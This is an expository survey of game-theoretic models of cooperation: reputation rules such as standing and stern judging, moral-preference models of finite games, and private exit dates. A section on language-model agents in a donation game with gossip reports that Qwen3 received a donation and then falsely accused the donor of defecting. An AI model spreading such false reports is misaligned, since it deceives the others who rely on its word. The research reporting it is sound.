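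Standing and stern judging stop the chain because refusing a bad recipient counts as a justified defection under both rules. The only people judged bad are then those whose donation to a good recipient failed. If 5% of donations fail, the share of good people, g, settles where g = 1 − 0.05g, or about 0.95.

Justified defection also fills a gap in Gauthier's argument, which gave nobody a reason to defend unconditional cooperators. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator could therefore exploit them. Under stern judging, a donor who helps an exploiter loses 1 unit and a good reputation, so donors have a reason to refuse. The incentive is weaker under standing, because donors keep their good reputation whether or not they help, and refusing saves them only the 1 unit.

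### The eight stable rules

In 2004 and 2006, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for every rule of this kind that could sustain cooperation. They let the verdict depend on the donor's action, the recipient's standing and the donor's own previous standing. This makes eight situations with two possible verdicts each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways of judging. A donor's choice could depend on both players' standing, which gives 2⁴ = 16 ways of acting and 4,096 combinations in all. Only eight of these, known as the leading eight, keep cooperation stable when the whole population adopts them.

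Under all eight rules, the donor gets the same verdict in five of the eight possible situations. Helping a good recipient makes the donor good and refusing one makes the donor bad, whatever the donor's earlier standing. A good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. The rules can differ when a good donor helps a bad recipient, a bad donor helps one, or a bad donor refuses one. Each of these three situations can have either verdict, which makes eight rules in total. They include standing and stern judging but not image scoring, under which a good donor becomes bad by refusing a bad recipient.

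*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) has since derived the exact conditions for stability with several kinds of error, and its result reproduces the leading eight. In Ohtsuki and Iwasa's work, however, "stable" means only that nobody gains by acting differently while the others go on judging in the same way. This doesn't settle whether people with a different way of judging could take over. Their model also assumes that everyone shares the same opinion of each person, as if one referee watched each donation and announced the verdict.

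Ordinary people don't clearly approve of justified defection. In *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity*, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani (2020) ran three experiments in Japan, with a different 200 people in each. Participants read about someone who helped or refused a person with a good or bad reputation. The three stories involved a colleague asking someone to take over a night shift, a neighbour asking for advice, and a donation game. Participants rated the donor on a scale from 3 to 15, with a midpoint of 9.

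| What the donor did | Median rating: night shift | Median rating: advice | Median rating: donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped a bad recipient | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused a bad recipient | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused a good recipient | 6 | 6 | 8 |

The ratings for justified defection clustered in the middle. If some participants had used image scoring and others standing, the ratings should have had a peak at each end. Yamamoto and his co-authors conclude that people withhold judgement and leave the donor's reputation unchanged, which would match one of the leading eight. But a middling rating could also mean that participants didn't know what to think, and they had nothing to lose by rating a character in a story.

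### One mistake, two verdicts

Without a referee, observers form their own opinions and sometimes misperceive what happened. Suppose Ann and Ben both use stern judging and everyone starts out good.

| What happens | Ann's verdict | Ben's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cara helps Dan, but Ben mistakes this for a refusal | Cara is good | Cara is bad |
| Ben refuses Cara | Ben is bad, because he refused a good recipient | Ben is good, because he refused a bad recipient |
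| Ann refuses Ben | Ann is good, because she refused a bad recipient | Ann is bad, because she refused a good recipient |

After three donor decisions, Ann and Ben each believe the other has defected against an innocent person, though both have followed the rule exactly. They won't find the error by reviewing each other's conduct, because the error was about Cara.

The same sequence occurs under standing, but the damage is easier to contain because both observers think well of Eve if she now helps Cara. Under stern judging, the disagreement about Cara spreads to Eve whatever she does. If she helps Cara, Ann thinks she is good for helping a good recipient and Ben thinks she is bad for helping a bad one. If she refuses, they swap verdicts.

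A short calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose Ann and Ben watch every donation and each independently misreads 5 per cent of them. The chance that exactly one of them misreads a given donation is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Under stern judging, if they agree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor unless exactly one of them misreads the act. If they disagree about the recipient, they will agree about the donor only if exactly one of them misreads it. Let A be the chance that they agree about a randomly chosen person. After each round of donations, its new value is

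0.905A + 0.095(1 − A) = 0.095 + 0.81A.

Starting from full agreement, A falls to about 0.91 after one round, 0.83 after two and 0.56 after ten. In the long run it is 0.5, the same as if the agents were tossing coins, and a lower error rate only delays this.

Uchida and Sasaki (2013), in *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity*, found the same collapse, with half the population counting as good. Stern-judging then no longer protects anyone from defectors, because a defector refuses to help everyone and any given observer thinks half of those people deserved it.

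### The same facts, different rules

Now suppose that Ann and Ben see everything correctly, but Ann uses standing and Ben uses stern judging. Dan has refused a good recipient, so both think he is bad. Cara helps him anyway. Ann still thinks Cara is good, and Ben now thinks she is bad. When Ben refuses Cara, he regards it as a justified defection and Ann regards it as unprovoked. Ann then refuses Ben for the same kind of reason, and he can't see what he did to deserve it. This quarrel is harder to resolve than the one about a mistake, because better information about Cara wouldn't help. (Differences over what counts as a fair share cause similar trouble in bargaining.)

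Uchida and Sigmund analysed what happens when these two rules compete. Their population also contains unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors. Everyone sees every donation correctly and judges donors by their latest act, though intended donations sometimes fail. Players tend to copy those who earn more. If unconditional cooperators, users of standing and stern judges each make up a third of the population and 5 per cent of intended donations fail, the equations give these results:

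| Type | Share that users of standing think good | Share that stern judges think good | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperators | 95% | 86% | 3.50 |
| Users of standing | 95% | 88% | 3.59 |
| Stern judges | 90% | 96% | 3.66 |

Stern judges do slightly better than users of standing because they help fewer people and have a lower opinion of users of standing than users of standing have of them. Their disagreements all start with the unconditional cooperators, who help bad recipients and so look good under standing but bad under stern judging. The unconditional cooperators earn the least and eventually disappear, after which the two kinds of judge always agree. If the two kinds together make up more than about 21 per cent of the population by then, the defectors die out too; otherwise, the defectors take over.

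Uchida and Sigmund describe the agreement between the surviving judges as a moral consensus, but it is an uncomfortable one because it required the people who helped everybody to disappear. Still, disagreement between these two rules can end as people copy those who succeed, whereas private mistakes keep creating new disagreements.

### Private mistakes and the leading eight

Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, tested all eight rules without a referee. They simulated a population of 50 in which each bystander saw a donation with probability 0.9 and anyone who learned of it misread it with probability 0.05. Each rule competed in its own contest with both unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection. Players tended to copy those who earned more and occasionally tried a strategy at random. The last column below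 gives the share of time the population used each rule.

| Rule | Good donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor helps a bad recipient | Bad donor refuses a bad recipient | Share of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Good | Good | Bad | 30% |
| L2, consistent standing | Bad | Good | Bad | 89% |
| L3, standing | Good | Good | Good | 0.5% |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | 0.1% |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | 0.5% |
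| L6, stern judging | Bad | Bad | Good | 0% |
| L7, staying | Good | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| L8, judging | Bad | Bad | Bad | 50%, with no cooperation |

Under all four rules that almost vanished, L3 to L6, a bad donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes good, so defectors can regain a good reputation by refusing each other. In a mixed population, users of these rules considered defectors good between 31 and 50 per cent of the time. Once defectors were in the majority, cooperation had almost no chance of returning. Under L8, everyone eventually considered everyone else bad, and its users behaved just like defectors.

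With both L1 and L7, the population cycled. Unconditional cooperators spread among users of the rule, defectors then exploited the unconditional cooperators, and eventually the rule returned. The Japanese participants seemed to use L1. Sasaki, Okada and Nakai (2017), in *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity*, had proposed L7 as a way of abstaining from judgement, since it leaves a donor's reputation unchanged whatever the donor does to a recipient with a bad one.

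Only consistent standing competed well against its rivals. Under this rule, two people in bad standing can regain good standing by helping each other, but they stay in bad standing if they refuse. Even so, cooperation in its population rarely exceeded 65 per cent. When everyone used the rule and saw every donation, cooperation fell below 70 per cent once observers misread more than 5 per cent of acts. The population always recovers from a single disagreement, but so slowly that new errors accumulate in the meantime. Hilbe and colleagues also found that variants differing from consistent standing in a single verdict or choice could displace it, so its success may depend partly on how few rivals it faced.

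### Proposed repairs

The simulated observers never talk to each other. Hilbe and his co-authors think real communities might do better because their members do talk, and they cite experiments in which gossip aligned people's opinions even when all of them had watched the same act. In the stern-judging calculation above, if Ann and Ben discussed their judgments after half of all donations and settled on a single verdict, their agreement would level off at 0.92 instead of 0.5. If they did so after only a tenth of donations, it would level off at 0.68.

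A community can also appoint someone to do the judging, but it then has to keep the judge honest. *Voting by Hands Promotes Institutionalised Monitoring in Indirect Reciprocity* (2016) models conditional cooperators who elect a monitor to watch their donations. Cooperation succeeds in the model if they respond to a poor monitor by electing a better one instead of changing how they treat each other. Relying on one monitor makes everyone agree about a person's reputation but doesn't make that reputation accurate, so a mistake by the monitor can give someone a bad reputation with the whole community.

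Generosity can also interrupt a quarrel. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* distinguishes generous actions from generous judgements. If Ann had helped Ben despite his bad reputation, he would have thought well of her and the dispute would have gone no further. But under stern judging, anyone who shared Ann's low opinion of Ben would now think badly of her too. Both kinds of generosity benefit defectors, and generous judgement has a drawback of its own if people forgive at random, because two observers will forgive different people, which creates new disagreements.

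Another option is to take other people's points of view. Marcus Krellner and The Anh Han proposed a strategy they called pleasing, in which donors consider how everyone else sees the recipient. Ben would have found that most people thought Cara was good, and helped her. This would have prevented the quarrel at its second step, but it also means that Ben would refuse an innocent person if most people believed a lie about her. Ann could similarly ask whether Ben's refusal was justified given what he believed about Cara. But she would need to know what he believed, and a defector can always claim he thought everyone he refused was bad.

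Graded scores make a single mistake matter less. Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) argue in *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* that such scores can make cooperation stable where simple labels of good and bad fail. Suppose Ben remembers Cara's last ten acts and thinks she is good if at least six of them looked like helping. If she always helps and he misreads 5 per cent of acts, the chance that he wrongly thinks she is bad is less than 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 20 if he judged her by a single act. But he also reacts more slowly when she changes. After ten donations, Cara could refuse four people in a row and he would still think she was good. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* uses a continuous scale and finds that the leading eight still differ in how quickly they recover from a disagreement.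 Their speed depends mainly on how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, which is also where standing and stern judging differ.

A good record may also lead a partner to mostly stop checking, which is how *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust. The paper's trusting strategy plays tit-for-tat until its partner has a good enough record, then cooperates and checks the partner's moves only occasionally. When checking reduces an agent's payoff, this strategy can do better than tit-for-tat and raise the overall level of cooperation, even when other agents build up trust in order to exploit it.

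Their model has no known last round, and a known last round can make defection worthwhile. In the running example, suppose Ann trusts Ben, checks one round in ten at random, and defects for good once she catches him defecting. If 16 or fewer rounds remain, Ben can expect to earn more by defecting in all of them than by cooperating to the end. If more remain, he is likely to be caught early enough to lose more than he gains.

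### Gossip between language models

Zhu and colleagues followed their analysis of the donation game with experiments on eight language models. Nine agents played 36 rounds, each with one donation decision, and no pair met twice. The researchers told the agents to be rational and far-sighted and to care only about their own payoffs, with a discount factor of 0.99. Only the donor and the recipient saw what the donor did. In the gossip condition, the recipient then wrote a message about it in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and every agent could read all earlier messages.

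Some groups knew the game would last exactly 36 rounds. Others thought it would go on indefinitely, but the researchers also stopped it after 36 rounds. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

| Model | No end, no gossip | No end, gossip | Known end, gossip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% |
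| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% |

(The published figures for a known end without gossip are identical to those for a second game, in which both agents choose at once, and the payoffs listed with them fit only that game. In it, GPT-4o mini cooperated 23 per cent of the time and the other models never did.)

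Gossip greatly increased cooperation in every model when the game had no stated end. With a known end, six of the eight models hardly ever helped, as backward induction implies for agents who all expect each other to be selfish. Zhu and her co-authors conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives while some chat models cooperate even when it doesn't benefit them. But DeepSeek-V3.1 stopped cooperating before a known end whether thinking was on or off, which gives little support to the idea that reasoning itself makes the difference. Among the models classed as chat models, only GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated before a known end.

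The agents also coped fairly well with defectors. When the researchers added an agent that always defected, the others helped it less and less as reports about it accumulated. In another test, two agents always defected, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else, and most models still earned more than these two. When the researchers replaced the messages with a bare 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents had been told which number meant approval. Even when told, several models did worse than with full messages.

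The games were short, and each agent was the donor only four times. There were also few runs, and the averages for Qwen3 and Gemini have standard errors of more than 20 percentage points. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025. The instructions told the agents that messages might affect how others treated them later, so the experiments don't show that models would discover the value of a reputation unprompted.

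The results also don't establish whether the models recognised justified defection. Zhu and her colleagues report reputation as each agent's number of donations minus its number of refusals, which is image scoring and counts every refusal against the donor. The set-up makes a justified refusal hard to report fairly, because the only witness is the agent who was refused. In the theoretical analysis, recipients tell the truth because lying would gain them nothing, although they gain nothing from honesty either. In one exchange, Qwen3 received a donation, then publicly condemned the donor for defecting and advised the others not to cooperate with him. A public log prevents private disagreements like Ann and Ben's, but here the agents who weren't present had only the false report to judge by.

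## The case for cooperating even when nothing can be gained later

Suppose Ann and Ben have cooperated for nine rounds, round 10 is the last, and nobody else will ever hear what they did. If Ben is about to cooperate, Ann would gain 2 by defecting, without risking retaliation or her reputation. Some people would still say that she owes Ben her cooperation, because he would lose 3 if she defected and his losses matter for their own sake. On this view, a known last round doesn't justify defecting, because fear of the consequences was never the reason to cooperate.

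Economists usually model such reasons by changing what the agent wants, as in the 1982 model with players who enjoy mutual cooperation. Backward induction is still valid, but it no longer has to start from mutual defection if Ann and Ben are both willing to cooperate in round 10. The models differ in what makes Ann willing, and so in which partners she would cooperate with at the end.

### A cost of betraying honest partners

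In *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, Lukyanov and Li (2025) study a prisoner's dilemma played once, in which each player is either honest or strategic. Honest players always cooperate. Strategic players weigh the payoffs, but incur a moral cost, m, if they defect on an honest partner. They incur no such cost for defecting on another strategic player, even one who cooperates.

Suppose Ann is strategic. Let h be the probability she gives to Ben being honest, and p the chance that he cooperates if he is strategic. In the running example, cooperating is worth 3h + 3p(1 − h) to her, and defecting is worth (5 − m)h + (1 + 4p)(1 − h). Cooperating is at least as good when (m − 2)h ≥ (1 + p)(1 − h), which gives

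h ≥ (1 + p)/(m − 1 + p).

The moral cost, m, has to be more than 2, or Ann would defect even on a partner she knew to be honest. If strategic players cooperate too, she cooperates when she thinks the chance that Ben is honest is at least 2/m, which is her gain from defecting on a cooperator divided by the moral cost. If strategic players always defect, the threshold is 1/(m − 1). When m is 6, the two thresholds are one third and one fifth.

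Here, unlike in the reputation models, suspecting that Ben always cooperates gives Ann a reason to cooperate. But if h is one quarter, she oddly cooperates when she expects a strategic Ben to defect and defects when she expects him to cooperate, because defecting against him then gains her 2 instead of 1, without guilt. Lukyanov and Li find the same effect between partners who know they differ in trust. As the trusting partner becomes more trusting, the doubtful one cooperates less.

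Their main question is whether it helps players to know each other's beliefs. For an example, raise the payoff from defecting on a cooperator to 7 and the moral cost to 20. Suppose also that a player who cooperates with a defector gets anything from −1 to 1, with every value equally likely, and that only that player knows the figure. In one population, partners hold the same belief and both know it. In the other, beliefs range evenly from 0 to 1 and nobody knows their partner's. Solving the model gives the chance that a strategic player cooperates:

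| Player's belief that the partner is honest | Partners know they share the belief | Partner's belief unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 58% | 0% |
| 0.18 | 80% | 63% |
| 0.19 | 89% | 100% |
| 0.20 or more | 100% | 100% |

In the second population, a strategic partner cooperates 82 per cent of the time on average, which makes defection tempting for a doubtful player. In the first, a doubtful player knows that the partner is equally doubtful and will often defect, so there is less to gain from defecting. The comparison reverses at a belief of 0.19, where a partner known to share the belief cooperates 89 per cent of the time. Differing beliefs therefore reduce cooperation where trust is low and increase it where trust is fairly high. Over all beliefs, the first population cooperates more in this example (88 per cent against 82), but Lukyanov and Li find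 the opposite for some smaller moral costs.

They don't explain honest players' motives, but they suggest several sources for the moral cost, including guilt and being shunned later. Guilt could still deter Ann in round 10, unlike the threat of being shunned.

### Caring more about people who care

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, lets concern for another player depend on that player's character. Each player adds the other's payoff to their own after multiplying it by

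(a + λb)/(1 + λ),

where a is the player's own altruism, b is how altruistic they believe the other to be, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much that belief matters. Both a and b lie between −1 and 1, and a negative weight means spite.

Levine uses the belief to explain behavior in the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts what is left or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. People often rejected demands of around $7, which suggests that they were spiteful, but if their spite had been fixed, they would have demanded more as proposers. Levine accounts for both behaviors by treating a large demand as evidence that the proposer is spiteful, so that even a fairly mild player may want to punish it.

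An estimated 28 per cent of people have an altruism of 0.29, 52 per cent have −0.22 and 20 per cent have −0.9, with λ estimated at 0.45. An altruist therefore gives a weight of 0.29 to another altruist's payoff, 0.13 to that of someone in the middle group, and −0.08 to that of someone in the most spiteful group.

This can explain generosity at a known last move. In a centipede experiment by McKelvey and Palfrey, the player with the last move could stop and take $3.20, leaving $0.80 for the other, or pass and take $1.60, leaving $6.40. Passing costs the player $1.60 and gives the other $5.60 more, so it is worthwhile if the weight on the other's money is at least 2/7, or about 0.29. Of the players who got that far, 18 per cent passed. In Levine's account, only an altruist would have passed twice to bring the game to that point, so the last player knows the partner is an altruist. A last player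 who passes for that reason would have stopped if the partner had belonged to the middle group.

The figure of 0.29 comes from this last move, so the model doesn't predict the generosity there. The earlier moves are a fairer test because nothing in the model is left to adjust. According to the model, players lost about 1.5 cents per game by departing from their best choices, compared with 14.5 cents if it assumes that everyone is selfish. The model does worse in other experiments, where it implies that nobody would simply give money to a stranger, though some people do. It also predicts more spite than Van Huyck and colleagues observed in a game about contributing to a shared fund.

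It also gives Ben little protection in round 10. Ann would have to give up 2 so that he gains 3, which is worthwhile to her only if she values his gain at least two thirds as much as her own. Even Levine's altruists, when paired with each other, give the other's payoff far less weight than that.

### Asking what would happen if both did the same

*Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) describes an agent that is partly Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. The agent gives weight k to the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does and weight 1 − k to the payoff it actually expects, so it is selfish when k is 0.

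| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 3(1 − k) + 3k = 3 | 0(1 − k) + 3k = 3k |
| **Ann defects** | 5(1 − k) + 1k = 5 − 4k | 1(1 − k) + 1k = 1 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann cooperates when 3 ≥ 5 − 4k, so k must be at least 1/2. If he defects, she cooperates when 3k ≥ 1, so k must be at least 1/3.

Cooperating with a defector takes less morality than cooperating with a cooperator. The moral part is the same in both cases, because mutual cooperation is worth 2 more than mutual defection whatever Ben does. The selfish part differs, since defecting gains Ann 2 against a cooperator and only 1 against a defector. With k at 0.4, she would cooperate if she were certain Ben would defect, and defect if she were certain he would cooperate. This may seem backwards, especially to anyone who thinks Ben has to earn her cooperation.

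These thresholds assume that Ann either always cooperates or always defects. Alger and Weibull also let agents choose at random and ask what would happen if both used the same probabilities. If Ann defects 1 per cent of the time against someone who always cooperates, she gains 0.02 on average. If both players did this, each would lose only about 0.01, because a player who defects while the other cooperates still gets 5. The moral loss outweighs the selfish gain only if k is above 2/3. Two agents with the same k therefore never cooperate if k is 1/4 or less and always cooperate if it is 2/3 or more. Between those values, they cooperate with probability (4k − 1)/(1 + k), which is 2/3 when k is 1/2.

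### Concern that grows with cooperation

Nine rounds of cooperation may also change how Ann feels about Ben. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) assumes that players start out selfish and care more about each other the longer they cooperate. If both have cooperated in every earlier round, a player in round t gives weight sᵗ⁻¹ to their own payoff and the rest to the pair's average payoff, where s is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how slowly selfishness fades. If either defects, both become completely selfish again.

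Defecting on a cooperator brings Ann 5 and the pair an average of 2.5, so in round 10 she values defecting at 5s⁹ + 2.5(1 − s⁹), or 2.5 + 2.5s⁹. Cooperating is worth 3, so she cooperates if s⁹ is at most 0.2, which means s is at most about 0.836. She has no reason to defect in earlier rounds, because defecting gains her at most 2 immediately and loses her 2 in every later round.

| s | Shortest game in which the pair can cooperate throughout |
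|---|---|
| 0.8 | 9 rounds |
| 0.9 | 17 rounds |
| 0.95 | 33 rounds |
| 0.99 | 162 rounds |

A longer game helps because it gives players more time to start caring about each other. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, though, since that concern doesn't develop between players who never cooperate.

Cooperation can fail in the middle of a game, when the future is already shorter but concern is still weak. Milchtaich and Weiss prove that this can't happen in their model if cooperation holds in the first and last rounds and the chance of continuing never falls in between. In a related model, players gradually learn that defecting wouldn't benefit them. In one example that lasts up to 40 rounds, defecting is better than continued cooperation only in round 15, and only slightly, but that is enough to destroy cooperation in all earlier rounds.

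As evidence, they cite an experiment by Brown and colleagues in which firms hired workers over 15 rounds and workers chose how much effort to make. In the last round, effort could no longer help anyone get rehired, but workers who had been with the same firm longer worked harder. Brown and colleagues call this loyalty. However, firms tended to rehire workers who made an effort, so the workers who stayed longest may have been loyal from the start instead of becoming loyal over time.

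### Whether others can exploit such agents

An agent with k at 1 cooperates with Ben even if he defects in all ten rounds, so she gets 0 and he gets 50. The other agents are harder to exploit. Levine's altruist cares less about someone who behaves spitefully, Lukyanov and Li's strategic player learns from one defection that the partner isn't honest, and the players in Milchtaich and Weiss turn selfish. But none of them can respond to a defection in round 10, the last round. If Ann comes to care about Ben and he only pretends to care about her, he defects in that round and gets 5.

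Such agents can still survive if they tend to meet their own kind, which biologists and economists call assortative matching. Let σ be the amount by which belonging to a type raises an agent's probability of meeting that type. A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability σ, so it averages σ + 5(1 − σ), or 5 − 4σ. The cooperators average 3, so the defector does worse than they do if σ is above 1/2. A rare cooperator among defectors averages 3σ, which is more than the defectors' average of 1 if σ is above 1/3.

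These are the same thresholds as for k. Alger and Weibull prove that when agents can't see each other's preferences, evolution favours a degree of morality, k, equal to σ. An agent with that k chooses what would work best for a rare newcomer, so a newcomer who behaves differently can't do better.

The reply works only where σ is high enough. If each child takes its values from one parent at random, σ between siblings is 1/2, and they would cooperate two thirds of the time in the running example. Alger and Weibull also imagine business graduates who find half their partners in their own class of 100, where a new ethics course influences 40 students on average. σ is then about 0.2, which is too low for any cooperation in the running example. With random matching, σ is 0 and selfishness is stable.

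### Who is owed cooperation

None of these models establishes whose interests Ann should count. Levine had to decide whether people in an experiment care about the experimenter, who keeps any money they don't receive. He saw no reason for them to feel differently about the experimenter than about each other, but he assumed the money was worth nothing to the experimenter and so left it out of the calculation.

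If people can see which group a partner belongs to, Alger and Weibull's model of assortative matching predicts some morality within groups and none between them. The business graduates would have a k of about 0.39 with classmates and 0 with everyone else. This may help explain why people favour their own group, but it is a poor justification for ignoring outsiders' losses.

The Kantian agent follows a rule and may not be thinking of Ben at all. Alger and Weibull imagine a country whose people all choose the first of two actions, in a game where players gain only if they choose differently. A fully Kantian visitor picks either action half the time, since that would be best if everyone did it. A selfish visitor always picks the second action, which also gives the local partner twice as much on average, so the locals would rather meet the selfish visitor.

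A defender of the view can accept that being kind to Ben doesn't benefit Ann. Evolution may have favoured concern for others because of its effect on payoffs, but that effect need not be Ann's reason for acting. By cooperating, she gives up the 2 she could gain at Ben's expense, but this doesn't show that she is mistaken if she thinks his loss matters.

Sceptics can reply that adding the right term to the payoffs could explain any behaviour. Levine partly answers this by using the same weights to explain several games. But a moral cost of fixed size also implies that Ann will betray Ben if she gains enough by it. If m is 6 and Ann is certain that Ben is honest, she cooperates when defecting would gain her 2 and defects when it would gain her 7. Someone who believes that she has a duty to Ben might say that no gain would be large enough to justify defecting, and a finite moral cost can't represent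 that belief.

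## What changes when agents have different horizons

Backward induction can fail even if Ann and Ben care only about their own payoffs and each is certain that the other does too, because the ten-round proof also assumed common knowledge of which round was the last. Real partners often know different things about when their relationship will end, and one may leave, or care less about the future, before the other does.

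### Knowing the end without common knowledge

Suppose each round has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. A computer draws the number of rounds in advance and shows each player two consecutive numbers, one of which is the true length. Ann's possible pairs are 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and so on, and Ben's are 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and so on. (If the game has only one round, the computer tells Ben so.) In a ten-round game, Ann sees 9 and 10, and Ben sees 10 and 11.

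Both plan to cooperate until they know that the current round is the last, and to defect for good after any defection. Ann will defect in round 10, which she knows must be the last. In round 9 she can't tell whether there will be a tenth. If round 9 is the last, Ben has seen 8 and 9, so he knows the game is ending and defects, and Ann loses 1 by cooperating. If there is a tenth round, Ben has seen 10 and 11, so he cooperates in round 9, and again in round 10 if Ann cooperated in round 9. She then gets 3 + 5 = 8 by cooperating in round 9 and 5 + 1 = 6 by defecting. The chance of a tenth round is 0.47, so her expected gain from cooperating is larger than her expected loss, and she cooperates. Similar calculations hold in earlier rounds and for Ben. They both cooperate for nine rounds, and in the tenth Ann defects while Ben cooperates.

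Ann knows that the game will last at most ten rounds, and Ben knows that it will last at most eleven. Ben has to allow for eleven rounds, in which case Ann would have different information and would have to allow for twelve, and so on without end. So no upper limit is common knowledge. If one were, the players could reason backward from it to round 1. A commonly known limit is therefore enough to justify defection, even if nobody knows exactly when the game will end, but a limit that each player knows only privately is not.

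Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in repeated games when the number of stages is not commonly known* (1999) proves that cooperation needs far less uncertainty than this. The players always know the number of rounds to within a fixed margin. With probability 1 − ε they know it exactly, know that they know it, and so on, for a number of layers equal to ε times the number of rounds. If ε is 0.01 and there are a thousand rounds, there are ten layers. With ten layers, backward induction can reach about the last ten rounds, but it would need 999 to reach round 1. The length of the game also deviates from its average by only an exponentially small amount, so the players have no real prospect of a much longer game.

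Neyman's theorem covers any stage game and almost any outcome that gives each player at least the minimum they could secure alone. It therefore shares the folk theorem's weakness of allowing unfair arrangements as readily as mutual cooperation. Larry Samuelson had already shown in 1987 that private information about the number of rounds could support cooperation. Heller notes in *Three Steps Ahead* (2013) that players cooperate almost all the time in both Neyman's and Samuelson's equilibria.

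### Private exit dates

People usually know their own plans better than their partners do. *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024) models two selfish partners who each know when they themselves will leave but not when the other will. A player who works loses P and gives the partner R. With P = 1 and R = 3, each gets 2 if both work and 0 if both shirk. If only one works, that player loses 1 and the other gets 3. After each round, each player stays with probability δ, and the partnership ends when either leaves.

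Suppose both follow a trigger strategy but shirk in their own last round, and Ann will leave after round 10. In round 9, working costs her P and brings her R in round 10 if Ben works then. He will do so only if he stays after round 9 and is also going to stay after round 10, because otherwise round 10 would be his own last. The chance of both is δ², so she works if

δ² × R ≥ P.

With these payoffs, δ must be at least √(1/3), or about 0.58. Ann has more to lose by shirking earlier, so the same condition is enough for every previous round. She works in round 9 because Ben doesn't know she is about to exploit him.

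The condition would be the same if neither player knew their own exit date, so this private knowledge makes cooperation no harder to sustain. The exact match depends on shirking being equally profitable whatever the partner does. In the running example, shirking gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, and δ has to be at least 0.64 with private dates and 0.71 if nobody knows their date. Private knowledge helps there because Ann would lose the chance to get 5 in her last round if she defected earlier.

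Publishing the departure dates destroys cooperation. Suppose both partners know that Ann leaves after round 10 and Ben after round 14. Round 10 is then a commonly known last round, and both will shirk in it. Ann therefore gains nothing by working in round 9, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, the total each partner can expect before learning their own date is about 9.5 if the dates stay private and 0 if they will be published.

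Salmi concludes that organisations may do better to tell workers about coming changes privately than to announce them. Both partners gain from this policy on average, but it works by keeping the partner who stays from knowing about the change. That partner loses 1 in the final round to the other, who knew it would be the last.

### When both may be leaving at once

Partners often have the same reason to leave. Salmi gives the example of a small law firm that may dissolve after its contract with a big client ends. Let α be the probability that Ann and Ben have the same exit date, and suppose their dates are otherwise independent. If Ben is leaving when Ann does, he will shirk in round 10 whatever she does in round 9.

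Salmi keeps the expected length of the partnership the same in both cases, which means that a shared exit date tends to come earlier than a personal one. When partnerships are long, learning her own date therefore raises Ann's estimate that Ben shares it from α to about 2α/(1 + α). The chance that he will outlast her is then (1 − α)/(1 + α). Working in round 9 pays only if this is above P/R, which requires

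α < (R − P)/(R + P).

With R = 3 and P = 1, the limit on α is 1/2. If α is 0.8, Ben has a one-in-nine chance of outlasting her, so working means giving up 1 for an average return of 1/3.

Above this limit the simple trigger strategy fails, but Salmi proves that a mixed strategy, in which players sometimes choose at random, works for any α below 1. Players cooperate until they are near their exit date, then begin to defect with some probability. Someone who is still cooperating is therefore less likely to be leaving soon, and this evidence accumulates until cooperating for one more round is worthwhile.

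The numbers are easiest to work out in a variant where a single event, such as a bankruptcy, ends the partnership for both. Suppose each player has independently had a 0.9 chance of learning its date. Uninformed players cooperate as long as the other does. Solving Salmi's equations for informed players gives these probabilities:

| Rounds left after this one | Chance that an informed player cooperates | Chance that a partner who has always cooperated is uninformed |
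|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 100% | 10% |
| 4 | 89% | 10% |
| 3 | 29% | 11% |
| 2 | 86% | 30% |
| 1 | 6% | 33% |
| 0 | 0% | 90% |

With one round left after the current one, Ann thinks there is a one-in-three chance that Ben is uninformed and will keep working. That chance is worth 3 × 1/3 = 1 to her, exactly what she gives up by working. So doubt about what Ben knows can support cooperation until the last five rounds, however long the game has been. If each player had a 0.99 chance of being informed, cooperation would begin to break down nine rounds from the end, and with a 0.999 chance, it would begin to break down thirteen rounds from the end.

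This strategy is demanding because Ann is indifferent between working and shirking in those rounds, and her only reason to choose between them in exactly these proportions is that doing so makes Ben indifferent too. Salmi also expects the result to fail if exit dates become more closely synchronised over time, or if partners gradually learn each other's dates, because the breakdown would then begin earlier and earlier.

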